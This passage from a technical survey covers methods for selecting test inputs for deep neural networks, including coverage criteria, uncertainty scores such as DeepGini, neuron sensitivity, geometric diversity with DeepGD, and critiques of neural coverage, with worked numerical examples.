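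Targets can be too fine for selection. If nearly every input produces a new combination, as with the top-k patterns in the previous section, nearly every input looks equally useful. Sun (2023), *HashC*'s first author, argues in the doctoral thesis *深度学习系统的覆盖测试与全局验证* that the criterion should be as fine as possible for judging whether a test set is adequate, but coarser for selection, so that it picks out a few valuable candidates.

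Sun proposes HeatC, a criterion with adjustable targets. HeatC extracts features from class activation maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that contributed most to the predicted class. It groups similar features into clusters, and each cluster is a target. Fewer clusters make the criterion coarser. Guo and colleagues class HeatC as a minimisation method. It selects inputs from clusters it has not yet covered and is designed to keep the selected inputs varied.

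HeatC's targets are groups of similar inputs, so a subset that covers them all includes some inputs from each group. Activating as many neurons as possible is a different goal, though it is also called coverage.

### Choosing between candidate batches

Additional ordering needs the coverage gain of each input, so it suits criteria that count targets. Shi, Yin and Shi (2025), in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*, instead measure coverage by comparing Markov models, which are tables of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. They identify a network's critical neurons by relevance propagation, the technique behind neuron path coverage, and build one table for the training data and one for the test data. The coverage score measures how much the two tables differ.

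Guo and colleagues describe how Shi and colleagues select inputs with this score:

1. Start with a small seed set.
2. Draw several candidate batches from the pool.
3. Calculate how much each batch would raise the coverage of the set chosen so far.
4. Add the batch that raises it most.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the set reaches the required size.

Suppose the budget is 100 inputs and each round compares 20 batches of ten, so that selection takes ten rounds and 200 coverage calculations. For the same budget, additional ordering on a pool of 10,000 would need almost a million gain calculations, although each may be simpler.

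The number and size of the batches determine how much coverage influences the result. If only one random batch is drawn per round, the method is random sampling. It becomes additional ordering when each batch is a single input and the whole pool is considered in every round. Batches of ten random inputs will often have similar coverage, so the best of 20 batches may cover only slightly more than a typical one, in which case the final subset will be fairly close to a random sample.

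The 63% guarantee does not apply to this method. A greedy search over a small sample of batches may miss the best next input. The score is also a difference between two probability tables, not a count of covered targets, so there is no general reason to expect diminishing returns.

### Shrinking a pool with DeepReduce

Minimisation reverses the maximum coverage problem by fixing the coverage and finding the fewest inputs that achieve it. Zhou, Li and colleagues designed DeepReduce, the two-stage method introduced earlier, to estimate a model's accuracy from fewer labels (*Cost-Effective Testing of a Deep Learning Model through Input Reduction*).

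DeepReduce begins with HGS, an older greedy algorithm from software testing. HGS prioritises inputs that activate neurons few other inputs activate, and it stops when the subset has the same neuron coverage as the pool. Because HGS covers rare neurons early, stopping it sooner to meet a fixed budget might give less coverage than additional ordering, which picks the input that adds the most new coverage at each step.

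The next phase matches the subset's output distribution to the pool's. For each neuron in the last layer, DeepReduce sorts the distinct output values from the pool and divides them into K sections of equal size. Zhou and colleagues give an example with nine outputs: 1, 2, 3, 9, 4, 7, 8, 1 and 10. With K = 2, the sections are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {7, 8, 9, 10}, which hold 5/9 and 4/9 of the outputs. A subset with only a third of its outputs in the lower section would under-represent that section.

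DeepReduce then repeats these steps:

1. For each last-layer neuron, find the most under-represented section.
2. Find the remaining inputs that fall into the largest number of these sections.
3. Of those inputs, add the one that brings the subset's distribution closest to the pool's.
4. Stop when the difference between the distributions is below a chosen limit, α.

It measures the difference by relative entropy, averaged over the m neurons in the last layer:

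KL(T, S) = (1/m) × sum over neurons i and sections j of P_T(i, j) × log(P_T(i, j) / P_S(i, j))

P_T(i, j) is the share of the pool whose output for neuron i falls in section j, and P_S(i, j) is the same share for the subset. The result is 0 when the two distributions match.

Zhou and colleagues tested DeepReduce on 15 image classifiers. The subsets averaged 7.5% of the pool, and the models' accuracy on them differed from their accuracy on the whole pool by 0.62 percentage points on average. Coverage may have contributed little to this result. In a pool of 10,000 images, 7.5% is 750, whereas Feng and colleagues needed only 22 to saturate NAC(0.75) on MNIST. If neuron coverage saturated anywhere near as quickly for Zhou and colleagues, DeepReduce selected most of the images in its output-matching phase.

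### Computing cost

Total ordering takes little computation because, once the profiles exist, it only requires counting and sorting. Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps. Additional ordering also requires updating the gains after every choice. If a program checks all m targets for all n inputs each time, a round takes mn steps and a full ordering takes on the order of mn² steps.

A team with a budget of N tests can stop after N rounds, which reduces the computation to about mnN operations. Selection often ends sooner because no remaining test adds coverage. Additional ordering with NAC(0.75) took Feng and colleagues 4 seconds on MNIST, against 2 seconds for total ordering, because only 22 rounds added coverage. KMNC(1,000) had a thousand times as many targets and 8,814 such rounds, and it took 34,045 seconds, or nearly nine and a half hours. At that speed, choosing only 200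 images would probably have taken less than half an hour. KMNC(10,000) was still running after 12 hours, whereas ordering by an uncertainty score took 0.45 seconds.

Huang and colleagues timed selections of 5% to 20% of the pool. NAC and KMNC took hundreds of seconds on smaller networks and around a thousand or more on larger ones, and the slowest KMNC runs took several hours. Weiss and Tonella, who repeated their experiments on 100 trained models per dataset, could not run KMNC with 1,000 or 10,000 sections in a reasonable time, so they used two. This made KMNC a much coarser criterion, because two images with opposite activation profiles could cover every section.

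For surprise coverage, calculating the surprise scores takes most of the time. Weiss and Tonella needed 1,060 seconds to calculate distance-based scores on MNIST, because the calculation compares each test image with many training images. Selecting images by their surprise buckets added less than a second.

Lazy evaluation, which Michel Minoux proposed in 1978, can reduce the computation needed for additional ordering without changing the result, except where inputs tie. Because returns diminish, an input's gain never rises, so its old gain is an upper limit on its current one. The program keeps the inputs sorted by their last known gain and recalculates only the one at the top. If its new gain is at least as large as the next input's last known gain, the program can choose it without checking the rest.

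In the four-input example, after the program chooses x₁, the old gains are 3 for x₂ and 2 each for x₃ and x₄. The program recalculates the gain for x₂, which has fallen to 0, and moves x₂ to the bottom. It then recalculates the gain for x₃, which is still 2. Since the gain for x₄ cannot be more than 2, the program chooses x₃ without recalculating x₄. This method avoids fewer recalculations under KMNC and TKNC, at least at first, because nearly all inputs start with the same gain.

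A program can also keep, for each target, a list of the inputs that cover it. When a selected input covers a new target, the program subtracts 1 from the gain of every input on that target's list, so it handles each pair of an input and a covered target only once. For KMNC on the MNIST pool, this takes at most 258 × 10,000, or about 2.6 million, subtractions, plus a search for the largest gain in each round. The nine-hour running time is therefore probably due more to a plain implementation than to the selection method itself.

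Zhou and colleagues could not hold the coverage records for 50,000 ImageNet photographs in memory at once, so they ran HGS on one batch at a time. The combined subset still had the full coverage of the pool, but it could contain more images than necessary, because images chosen from different batches may cover the same neurons.

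## Choosing the inputs most likely to be misclassified

A team that labels inputs only to find errors can estimate how likely the model is to misclassify each input and label those with the highest estimates first. This is the main alternative to coverage-guided selection, and it doesn't require measuring coverage.

Let q(x) be the chance that the model misclassifies input x. The expected number of faults in a subset S is

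expected faults(S) = sum of q(x) over all x in S

Expected values add up even when errors tend to occur together, so the N inputs with the highest q give the highest expected number of faults. A subset chosen for its coverage can match but not exceed that number. Suppose a pool has 100 inputs with a 50% chance of error and 9,900 with a 2% chance. With 100 labels, a team will find 50 faults on average by choosing the riskiest inputs and about 2.5 by sampling at random.

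Nobody knows q before labelling, but ranking the inputs only requires a score that increases with q. The dispute is therefore about whether a good enough score exists and whether maximising the number of faults found is the right goal.

Feng and colleagues proposed DeepGini, the best-known score. They point out that scores seldom tie, because different inputs rarely produce exactly the same output probabilities. They add that the tester doesn't need access to the network's internals, which the owner may want to keep private.

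### Four scores from the output probabilities

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the model's output probabilities for an input, with p_max the highest and p_second the second highest. Four common uncertainty scores are:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

Top-probability score = 1 − p_max

Gap score = 1 − (p_max − p_second)

Entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

DeepGini is the chance that two random draws from the output probabilities give different classes. Feng and colleagues explain it with a bag of shapes. If half are triangles and half are circles, two draws (putting the first shape back) differ half the time. If 90% are triangles, they differ only 18% of the time. Similarly, an output spread over several classes suggests that the model can't distinguish them.

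For the output (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the squares add up to 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the DeepGini score is 0.62. For (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), they add up to 0.66, so the score is 0.34. The table includes two more outputs from Feng and colleagues' example and shows the other three scores, using natural logarithms for entropy.

| Output | DeepGini | Top probability | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
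| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.03 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 |

With two classes, all four scores always put the inputs in the same order. If the higher probability is p, the lower one is 1 − p, and the scores become 2p(1 − p) for DeepGini, 1 − p for the top probability, 2(1 − p) for the gap, and −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) for entropy. Each score falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so each ranks the inputs from the lowest p to the highest. Weiss and Tonella tried all four on film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, and the APFD values were identical.

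With more than two classes, the scores can rank inputs differently, but only slightly when the model is confident. If the top probability among ten classes is 0.9, DeepGini is between 0.18 and 0.189, however the model divides the other 0.1. If the top probability is 0.5, DeepGini can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.72. The rankings therefore differ mostly in how they order inputs the model is unsure about.

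For the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the top-probability and gap scores rank the first as more uncertain, while DeepGini (0.50 against 0.56) and entropy (0.69 against 0.95) rank the second as more uncertain. If the output probabilities are accurate, 1 − p_max equals q(x), so the model has a 50% chance of being wrong about the first input and a 40% chance of being wrong about the second, and the top-probability score ranks them correctly. DeepGini and entropy also depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability, which doesn't affect the chance of error.

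Feng and colleagues acknowledged that entropy is almost equivalent to DeepGini but chose DeepGini because squares are simpler to compute than logarithms. Weiss and Tonella later found no significant difference between DeepGini and the simpler scores, so the choice of formula seems to matter little.

A slower method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times on the same input with a random set of neurons switched off each time. If 150 of 200 runs predict the most common class, the input's score is 1 − 150/200 = 0.25. Weiss and Tonella needed 221 seconds to rank MNIST images this way, compared with about one second for DeepGini.

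### Ranking by surprise

Surprise adequacy can also estimate risk. The team sorts the pool from most to least surprising and takes the first N inputs, on the assumption that a model is more likely to be wrong about inputs unlike those it trained on. Weiss and Tonella found that this often worked better than surprise coverage, which also selects familiar inputs for labeling.

This method reads the network's internal activations, as coverage does, but it scores each input separately. It belongs with DeepGini because an input's rank doesn't depend on which inputs the team has already chosen. The likelihood-based version also works on models that output a number, such as a steering angle, whereas DeepGini needs class probabilities.

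A faster alternative to the distance-based version summarises the training activations by their average and how they vary together, then uses this summary to measure how far a new input lies from the average (the Mahalanobis distance). On MNIST, this took Weiss and Tonella 60 seconds instead of 1,060, but the rankings were somewhat worse.

### When the riskiest inputs look alike

The expected number of faults does not depend on whether the chosen inputs resemble one another. Suppose a pool contains 50 consecutive video frames of the same blurred road sign. If the model's prediction is uncertain for one frame, it is probably uncertain for all of them, and an uncertainty ranking will group them near the top. The team could label all 50 frames and learn about only one problem. Additional-coverage ordering would move the second frame down the list because it would add almost no coverage.

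Huang and colleagues counted the fault types among the selected inputs. In two of eight settings, DeepGini found fewer types than random selection, although it found more faults.

One remedy is to rank inputs within groups. Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization (MCP) groups inputs by their two most probable classes. For example, images whose most probable class is 7 and second most probable is 1 form one group. MCP then takes the most uncertain inputs evenly from every group. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this works only when there are few classes. Ten classes give 90 groups, but 100 classes give 9,900, far more than a budget of 1,000 labels can cover, so the selection becomes close to random.

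Adaptive test selection (ATS), which Gao, Feng and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022), includes variety in the score. It maps each input's three highest output probabilities to a position on a plane and calculates how much of the plane the input covers. It then uses the difference between this and what the whole set covers to decide which inputs are likely faults. The aim is a subset whose outputs differ from one another. An image for which the model ranks 7 first, 1 second and 9 third would be less useful if the subset already contained several with nearly the same probabilities, and a slightly less uncertain image with a different pattern could be the better choice.

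ATS is close to coverage-guided selection, except that it targets patterns in the model's output instead of neurons. These patterns are easier to connect to errors, because a fault is itself a wrong output. But the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes have 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered triples, and 100 classes have 970,200. When Hu and colleagues ran ATS, it took between 2 and 31 seconds to rank a ten-class pool and more than an hour to rank a 100-class one.

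### Confident errors

A more serious objection is that a model can be confidently wrong. If a network gives 0.99 to the wrong class, the input's DeepGini score is at most about 0.02, so it ranks near the bottom and a team that labels only the top-ranked inputs will miss it.

Whether missing high-confidence errors matters depends partly on how accurate the model's probabilities are. If the model is right 99% of the time when its top probability is 0.99, a team would need to label about 100 such inputs to find one error. By labelling 100 inputs with a top probability of 0.5, the team would find about 50. A team that wants to find as many errors as possible is then right to skip the confident inputs.

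Weiss and Tonella note that the top-probability score typically underestimates the chance of a fault. The ranking can still be correct, for example if the model is right 90% of the time when it outputs 0.99 and 70% of the time when it outputs 0.9. The ranking fails when the model is confident but often wrong about a whole group of inputs, such as photographs from a new type of camera. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add that the outputs of a poorly trained model are unreliable in general.

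Confident errors may also do more harm than others. A hospital could send every scan with a low top probability to a doctor and accept the model's answer for the rest. Only the confident errors would then reach patients, so they would be the most worth finding in testing.

Experimenters often test confidence-based rankings on adversarial images, but the results depend heavily on which attack they use and how they set it up. An attack can stop as soon as the prediction changes or continue until the model is confident in the wrong class. Chen, Ge and Zheng (2022), in *ActGraph*, say that the Carlini-Wagner attack can make a network highly confident in the wrong class, which defeats these rankings. Weiss and Tonella make the opposite complaint about Feng and colleagues' tests of DeepGini on adversarial images. They say that most attacks change an image only until the wrong class is slightly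 more probable than the right one. The right class therefore keeps a high probability, which makes the image easy for DeepGini to find.

Selection methods that use internal activations can still miss misclassified inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that when a network misclassifies an ordinary image, the image's hidden-layer activations may already resemble those of the wrong class. For example, if the activations for an odd-looking 7 lie among those of the training 1s, distance-based surprise adequacy compares the 7 with those 1s and gives it a low score.

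### Neuron sensitivity selection

Neuron sensitivity selection (NSS), from Huang and colleagues, looks for unstable inputs by altering each one slightly and measuring how much the neurons' outputs change. If x′ is the altered version of x and Nᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i, the score is

NSS(x) = sum over i of |Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x′)|

The method works as follows:

1. Draw a random 10% of the pool and make an altered copy of each input, for example by rotating, shifting or blurring it.
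2. For each neuron, add up how much its output changes across these pairs, and keep the 10% of neurons that change most.
3. Alter every input in the pool once, and compute its score using only those neurons.
4. Select the N inputs with the highest scores.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the score with four inputs and two neurons. Each cell below shows a neuron's output before and after the alteration.

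| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| x₂ | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| x₃ | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| x₄ | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.45 | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 |

The order is x₃, x₁, x₄, x₂, so a team that can label only two inputs would choose x₃ and x₁. Before the alteration, both inputs produce the same activations in the two neurons, 0.4 and 0.5. Any coverage criterion applied to these neurons would therefore treat the inputs as duplicates, and additional ordering would not choose both while another input could still add coverage. NSS uses the same neurons as a coverage criterion, but to estimate how close the network is to changing its behaviour.

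Huang, Bu and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use internal neurons in the journal version of the work, *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*. They applied the DeepGini formula to the last hidden layer. On two networks that classify digits, this found fewer faults than random selection. An even spread of values indicates indecision in the output layer, where each value stands for a class, but not among hidden neurons, which don't stand for classes.

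To check whether models misclassify more sensitive inputs more often, Huang and colleagues divided each pool into ten groups by NSS score and measured the model's accuracy on each group. The correlation between score and accuracy ranged from −0.92 to −0.99 across eight combinations of dataset and network. This is good evidence of a trend, but averaging over large groups hides most of the variation between individual inputs, so the score predicts individual errors far less well than it predicts group accuracy. Huang and colleagues also made the pools by applying seven kinds of alteration to standard test images, then used the same seven kinds to compute the scores, so the relationship might be weaker in a pool of ordinary photographs.

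The score is noisy too, because the program picks one alteration at random for each input. One image may get a 25-degree rotation and another a small change in brightness, and the first may score higher for that reason alone. Averaging over several alterations would probably help, but it would require more runs of the network.

Huang and colleagues argue that NSS can catch confident errors that DeepGini misses, such as those caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network answer wrongly with high confidence. This is plausible, but they tested NSS only on images altered by rotation, blurring and similar changes, not on backdoor inputs. Like DeepGini, NSS would give a low score to a confident error that persists when the input is slightly altered.

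### Testing the rankings on misleading inputs

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of these objections in their journal article *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (2025). They tested eight fault-finding methods and random selection on five image datasets, with two networks for each dataset. The datasets covered digits, house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, and each had between 10 and 100 classes.

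The eight methods were DeepGini, the top-probability score, Monte Carlo dropout, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), MCP, ATS, PRIMA and TestRank. PRIMA makes many altered versions of both the input and the model, records how often the prediction changes, and uses these records to train a second model that ranks inputs. TestRank trains a model on how close each input is to labeled inputs.

Hu and colleagues then created two kinds of misleading image. The model classified the first kind correctly but with great uncertainty. On most datasets, the top probability had to be at most 0.5 and no more than 0.01 above the second-highest. The model misclassified the second kind confidently, with a top probability above 0.95. Some thresholds differed for the two datasets with more than ten classes. With 100 classes, for example, a wrong answer counted as confident if its probability was above 0.5.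 A genetic algorithm produced both kinds by repeatedly changing the contrast, brightness, blur and noise of real images and keeping the versions closest to the target.

The budget was 10% of the test set, or 1,000 labels for a pool of 10,000. In each experiment, Hu and colleagues added as many misleading images as there were labels in the budget. They measured success by dividing the number of faults found by the number of faults in the pool or the budget, whichever was smaller. The table shows averages over all ten networks.

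| Method | Ordinary pool | Uncertain correct images added | Confident errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 70% | 9% | 45% |
| DeepGini | 69% | 14% | 45% |
| ATS | 67% | 39% | 44% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64% | 26% | 42% |
| DSA | 61% | 16% | 18% |
| PRIMA | 55% | 30% | 26% |
| MCP | 47% | 21% | 41% |
| TestRank | 25% | 19% | 30% |
| Random | 14% | 13% | 18% |

Images that the model classified correctly but with uncertainty reduced performance the most. The top-probability score fell from 70% to 9%, below random selection (a relative drop of 86.85%, calculated from the unrounded figures). ATS and PRIMA held up best. Hu and colleagues suggest that ATS benefits from choosing varied output patterns, and that PRIMA benefits because the model's prediction for these images often stays the same when the image changes.

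This is close to the worst possible case for an uncertainty ranking. There were as many decoys as labels, so a method that ranked perfectly by uncertainty could use every label on a decoy. The algorithm also kept only images that the model classified correctly, whereas in an ordinary pool, a model with reasonably accurate probabilities would be wrong about roughly half of the images to which it gave a top probability of 0.5. The result shows that someone can defeat these rankings on purpose, or that a very unusual pool could do so by accident, but not that the rankings usually fail.

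DeepGini and the top-probability score found almost none of the 1,000 confident errors that Hu and colleagues added, which confirms the objection. Random selection found about 9% of them, as expected when drawing 1,000 of 11,000 images. But the fall from 69% to 45% doesn't mean that DeepGini found fewer faults than before. One of the digit networks misclassified 193 of its 10,000 test images, and DeepGini found 92% of them, or about 178. With the added errors, its score was 18%, but this was now a share of the 1,000 images selected, so it had found about 180 faults, evidently nearly the same ones as before. On a house-number network that already had more faults than the budget could cover, its score was 57% both times.

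DSA's fall to the level of random selection is harder to explain. DSA compares each image with the training data, so adding images to the pool should not change the existing images' scores. On the house-number network, the added errors took up only about 90 of the 1,000 places, yet DSA's total fell from about 470 faults to 210. Hu and colleagues suggest that the new images disturb the distances between test and training data, but this does not follow from the definition of DSA, and their implementation may be the cause.

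They also report that confident errors reduced the scores by 39.80% on average. That figure is doubtful because it is calculated from starting values of 93% for MCP and 76% for TestRank, while the paper elsewhere gives 47% and 25% for the ordinary pools.

The misleading images also made retraining less effective. Hu and colleagues split each pool in half, retrained the models on images selected from one half and measured their accuracy on the other. When the pool included images that the model classified correctly but with uncertainty, 55 of 80 retrained models became less accurate. Random selection went from an average gain of 1.62 percentage points to a loss of 0.97, so the rankings were not the only cause. DeepGini's gain fell from 4.04 points to 0.29.

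Two other methods in the study, CES and PACE, select a representative subset for estimating accuracy. Both use the outputs of a hidden layer. The choice of layer often determined whether they did better or worse than random selection, and no layer was best for every network.

Hu and colleagues advise against relying on output probabilities alone and suggest combining them with features of the input. They left coverage methods out of the study because these were designed for a different purpose, so the results give no evidence that coverage would work any better on the same images. A team worried about confident errors could also spend part of its budget on a random sample. The sample would include these errors only as often as they occur, but it would not systematically exclude them as an uncertainty ranking does.

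## Measuring variety in inputs and features instead of single neurons

When testers choose inputs by uncertainty, they can use up their labelling budget on near-identical inputs that reveal the same error. Coverage criteria are meant to prevent this by spreading the chosen inputs across the network's behaviour. Some researchers agree that a test set should be varied but think counting neurons is a poor way to measure variety.

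The argument for varied test inputs is that errors tend to cluster. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, note that inputs that make ordinary software fail are often close together, and that many of a network's mistakes share a cause. They doubt that neuron coverage is a good measure of variety. Code coverage rests on the assumption that inputs which run the same code either all fail or all pass, but a network can misclassify an adversarial image that is almost identical to one it classifies correctly. More varied inputs also don't reliably raise neuron coverage.

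Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to measuring neurons separately, because neurons work together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. For one input both output 1, and for another both output 0. Under neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5, these two inputs cover both neurons. If KMNC divides each neuron's range into two sections, they cover all four sections. Adding an input for which A is high and B is low would not raise coverage under either criterion, even if no test has sent that combination to the next layer.

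### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure variety in the images themselves, using a score called geometric diversity. It takes four steps:

1. Run each image through VGG-16, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and record the activations just after its last convolutional layer. These numbers are the image's features, which reflect things like shape and colour.
2. Rescale each feature so that its lowest value in the set is 0 and its highest is 1. This stops features with large values from dominating.
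3. Put the features in a matrix V, with one row per image, and multiply V by its transpose. Each entry of the result is the dot product of two images' features, a measure of their similarity.
4. Calculate the determinant of that matrix.

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the feature vectors span. For two images, this shape is a parallelogram. In a simplified example with two features per image, image a = (0.8, 0.2) is similar to b = (0.7, 0.3) and dissimilar to c = (0.3, 0.7).

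| Pair | Dot products | Determinant | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a·a = 0.68, b·b = 0.58, a·b = 0.62 | 0.68 × 0.58 − 0.62² = 0.01 | 0.1 |
| a and c | a·a = 0.68, c·c = 0.58, a·c = 0.38 | 0.68 × 0.58 − 0.38² = 0.25 | 0.5 |

The dissimilar pair scores 25 times as high as the other pair. The vectors b and c have the same length, so this difference comes entirely from their directions.

Adding an image multiplies the squared volume by the square of that image's distance from the space that the other images span. A near-copy has a distance close to 0, so adding it reduces the volume to almost 0. An exact copy makes the score 0, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues delete duplicates first. The score is also 0 for the vectors (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), because they point in the same direction, even though one is twice as long.

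The determinant can become too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm. If each image has 512 features, any set of more than 512 images has a determinant of 0, because their feature vectors can't all be linearly independent. To select more images, a team has to take features from an earlier layer that has more of them. Scores for sets of different sizes aren't comparable, because adding an image at a distance of less than 1 lowers the score. This doesn't matter when the test budget fixes the size of the set.

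Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether three diversity measures rise with variety. They drew 20 sets of 100 images, each from a single class, then replaced some of the images with ones from other classes, adding one class at a time up to a total of ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features also rose, with a few dips. The third measure, based on how well a set of images compresses, barely changed and took about an hour per set, so they dropped it. The check shows that geometric diversity can detect a mixture of classes, but not how well it measures variety within a class, such as differently drawn 7s.

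The team can choose its inputs without running the model under test, which matters when each run occupies a flight simulator. It doesn't need access to the model's internals or training data either. However, the measured differences between images depend on VGG-16's features. VGG-16 was trained on photographs of objects, so its features may miss differences that cause a digit classifier to make mistakes.

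In experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, test sets with higher geometric diversity tended to contain more distinct faults, although the correlations were modest. Selecting for variety alone does not favor inputs that the model gets wrong, so if the model is accurate, a very varied subset could still consist almost entirely of inputs it gets right.

### DeepGD

DeepGD, the later method from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, adds that preference. It scores each subset on its geometric diversity and on the average DeepGini score of its inputs, and looks for subsets that do well on both. Often no subset is best on both, so the search keeps each subset that no other subset beats on one score without doing worse on the other. These subsets form the Pareto front.

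DeepGD finds them with a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which improves a population of subsets over many generations:

1. Draw 700 random subsets, each with N inputs.
2. Pair up subsets and combine them. Sort the inputs in each by DeepGini score and pick a random cut. If N is 10 and the cut is at 6, the first new subset gets the six most uncertain inputs from one parent and the four most uncertain from the other. The second gets the leftovers. Replace any duplicates with random inputs.
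3. Alter some of the new subsets. Find the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini scores, and replace the half of them that add least to the subset's diversity with random inputs from the pool.
4. Keep the subsets with the best combinations of scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 generations.

With a budget of 100, step 3 examines two inputs and replaces one. Measuring diversity is slow, so checking only two inputs saves a lot of time. A full run considers roughly 700 × 300 = 210,000 subsets. This is a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, so the run may not find the best one.

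Aghababaeyan and colleagues found evidence that their changes to the standard search algorithm help DeepGD detect faults. They used a budget of 100 and counted each cluster of similar errors as one fault. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DeepGD had a fault detection rate of 59.67%. This fell to 54% without the sorting in step 2 and to 49% when step 3 replaced inputs at random. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the rate fell from 39.56% to 31% without the sorting and to 32.5% with random replacement.

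The search ends with a whole front of subsets, but the team can label only one. DeepGD imagines an ideal point that combines the highest diversity and the highest average DeepGini score found anywhere on the front, then picks the subset closest to it:

distance = √((highest diversity − diversity of S)² + (highest Gini − Gini of S)²)

As published, this formula doesn't put the two scores on the same scale. A DeepGini score can't exceed 0.9 with ten classes, while two sets of four digit images that Aghababaeyan and colleagues use as an example have diversity scores of 13.20 and 18.28. Suppose the front contains three subsets:

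| Subset | Diversity | Average Gini | Distance | Distance with both scores rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| B | 148 | 0.65 | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| C | 140 | 0.70 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

The formula picks A, the most diverse subset, although B is the obvious compromise. Unless the program rescales the scores first, the final choice probably depends almost entirely on diversity.

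DeepGD took between 200 and 850 seconds, compared with about five seconds for DeepGini, but this is still little compared with the effort of labelling. Its fault detection rate was stable, with a standard deviation of at most 2.1 percentage points over ten runs. DeepGD usually found slightly more distinct faults than ranking by DeepGini alone. However, it needs the model's output probabilities for the whole pool, which geometric diversity alone does not. Like DeepGini, it is also likely to miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

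### Neural coverage

Yuan and colleagues still use the activations of the network under test, but they score each layer as a whole. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023. It measures how much the neurons' outputs vary across a test set and how far they vary together. If oᵢ is the output of neuron i, the covariance of neurons i and j is

cov(i, j) = average over the inputs of (oᵢ − mean of oᵢ) × (oⱼ − mean of oⱼ)

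When i and j are the same neuron, this is the neuron's variance. For a layer with m neurons,

layer score = (1/m²) × sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)|

NLC is the sum of the layer scores. It uses no thresholds or buckets, so a small change in activation changes the score only slightly.

Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a good criterion. It should use continuous outputs and reflect the correlations, distribution and density of a layer's outputs. It should also be able to use the training data, run as matrix operations, update with little computation as new inputs arrive, and need no settings. By their count, NLC is the only criterion that meets all eight, but they chose the requirements themselves, which favors NLC. NLC is fast, taking 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet50, compared with 2.3 seconds for plain neuron coverage.

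Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage criteria respond to variety or just to quantity by comparing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with noisy copies of only 100 of them. They expected the real test set to score highest, followed by 100,000 noisy copies and then 10,000 noisy copies. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage of the training data on ResNet50.

| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
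|---|---|---|---|
| NAC(0.75) | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| KMNC(100) | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| TKNC(10) | 0.38% | 0.68% | 0.36% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gave the expected order. The older criteria gave the highest score to the largest set, although it contained only 100 different pictures.

Yuan and colleagues also used coverage to guide how they altered images, keeping an altered image only if it raised the score. With NLC, 8,716 of 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random alterations. This is good evidence that NLC can guide test generation. But the program could try up to 50 alterations before keeping one, which a team choosing from a fixed pool can't do. Neither experiment used NLC to select inputs for labelling.

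### The case against neural coverage

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* argues that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. Two of the paper's five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped to create surprise adequacy, a rival to NLC that did poorly in the noisy-copies experiment. But the main objection rests on simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

Suppose we score a test set by the variance of a neuron's activations. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score falls by more than a third, even though the larger set contains every test in the smaller one and the new tests might be important boundary cases.

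Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall, so they update the score only when it rises. The critics point out that this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the program ignores +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

To measure the effect of input order, the critics shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These differences are modest, but they could easily reverse a close comparison between two test sets. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* also found that a variant called NLC+ was sensitive to input order.

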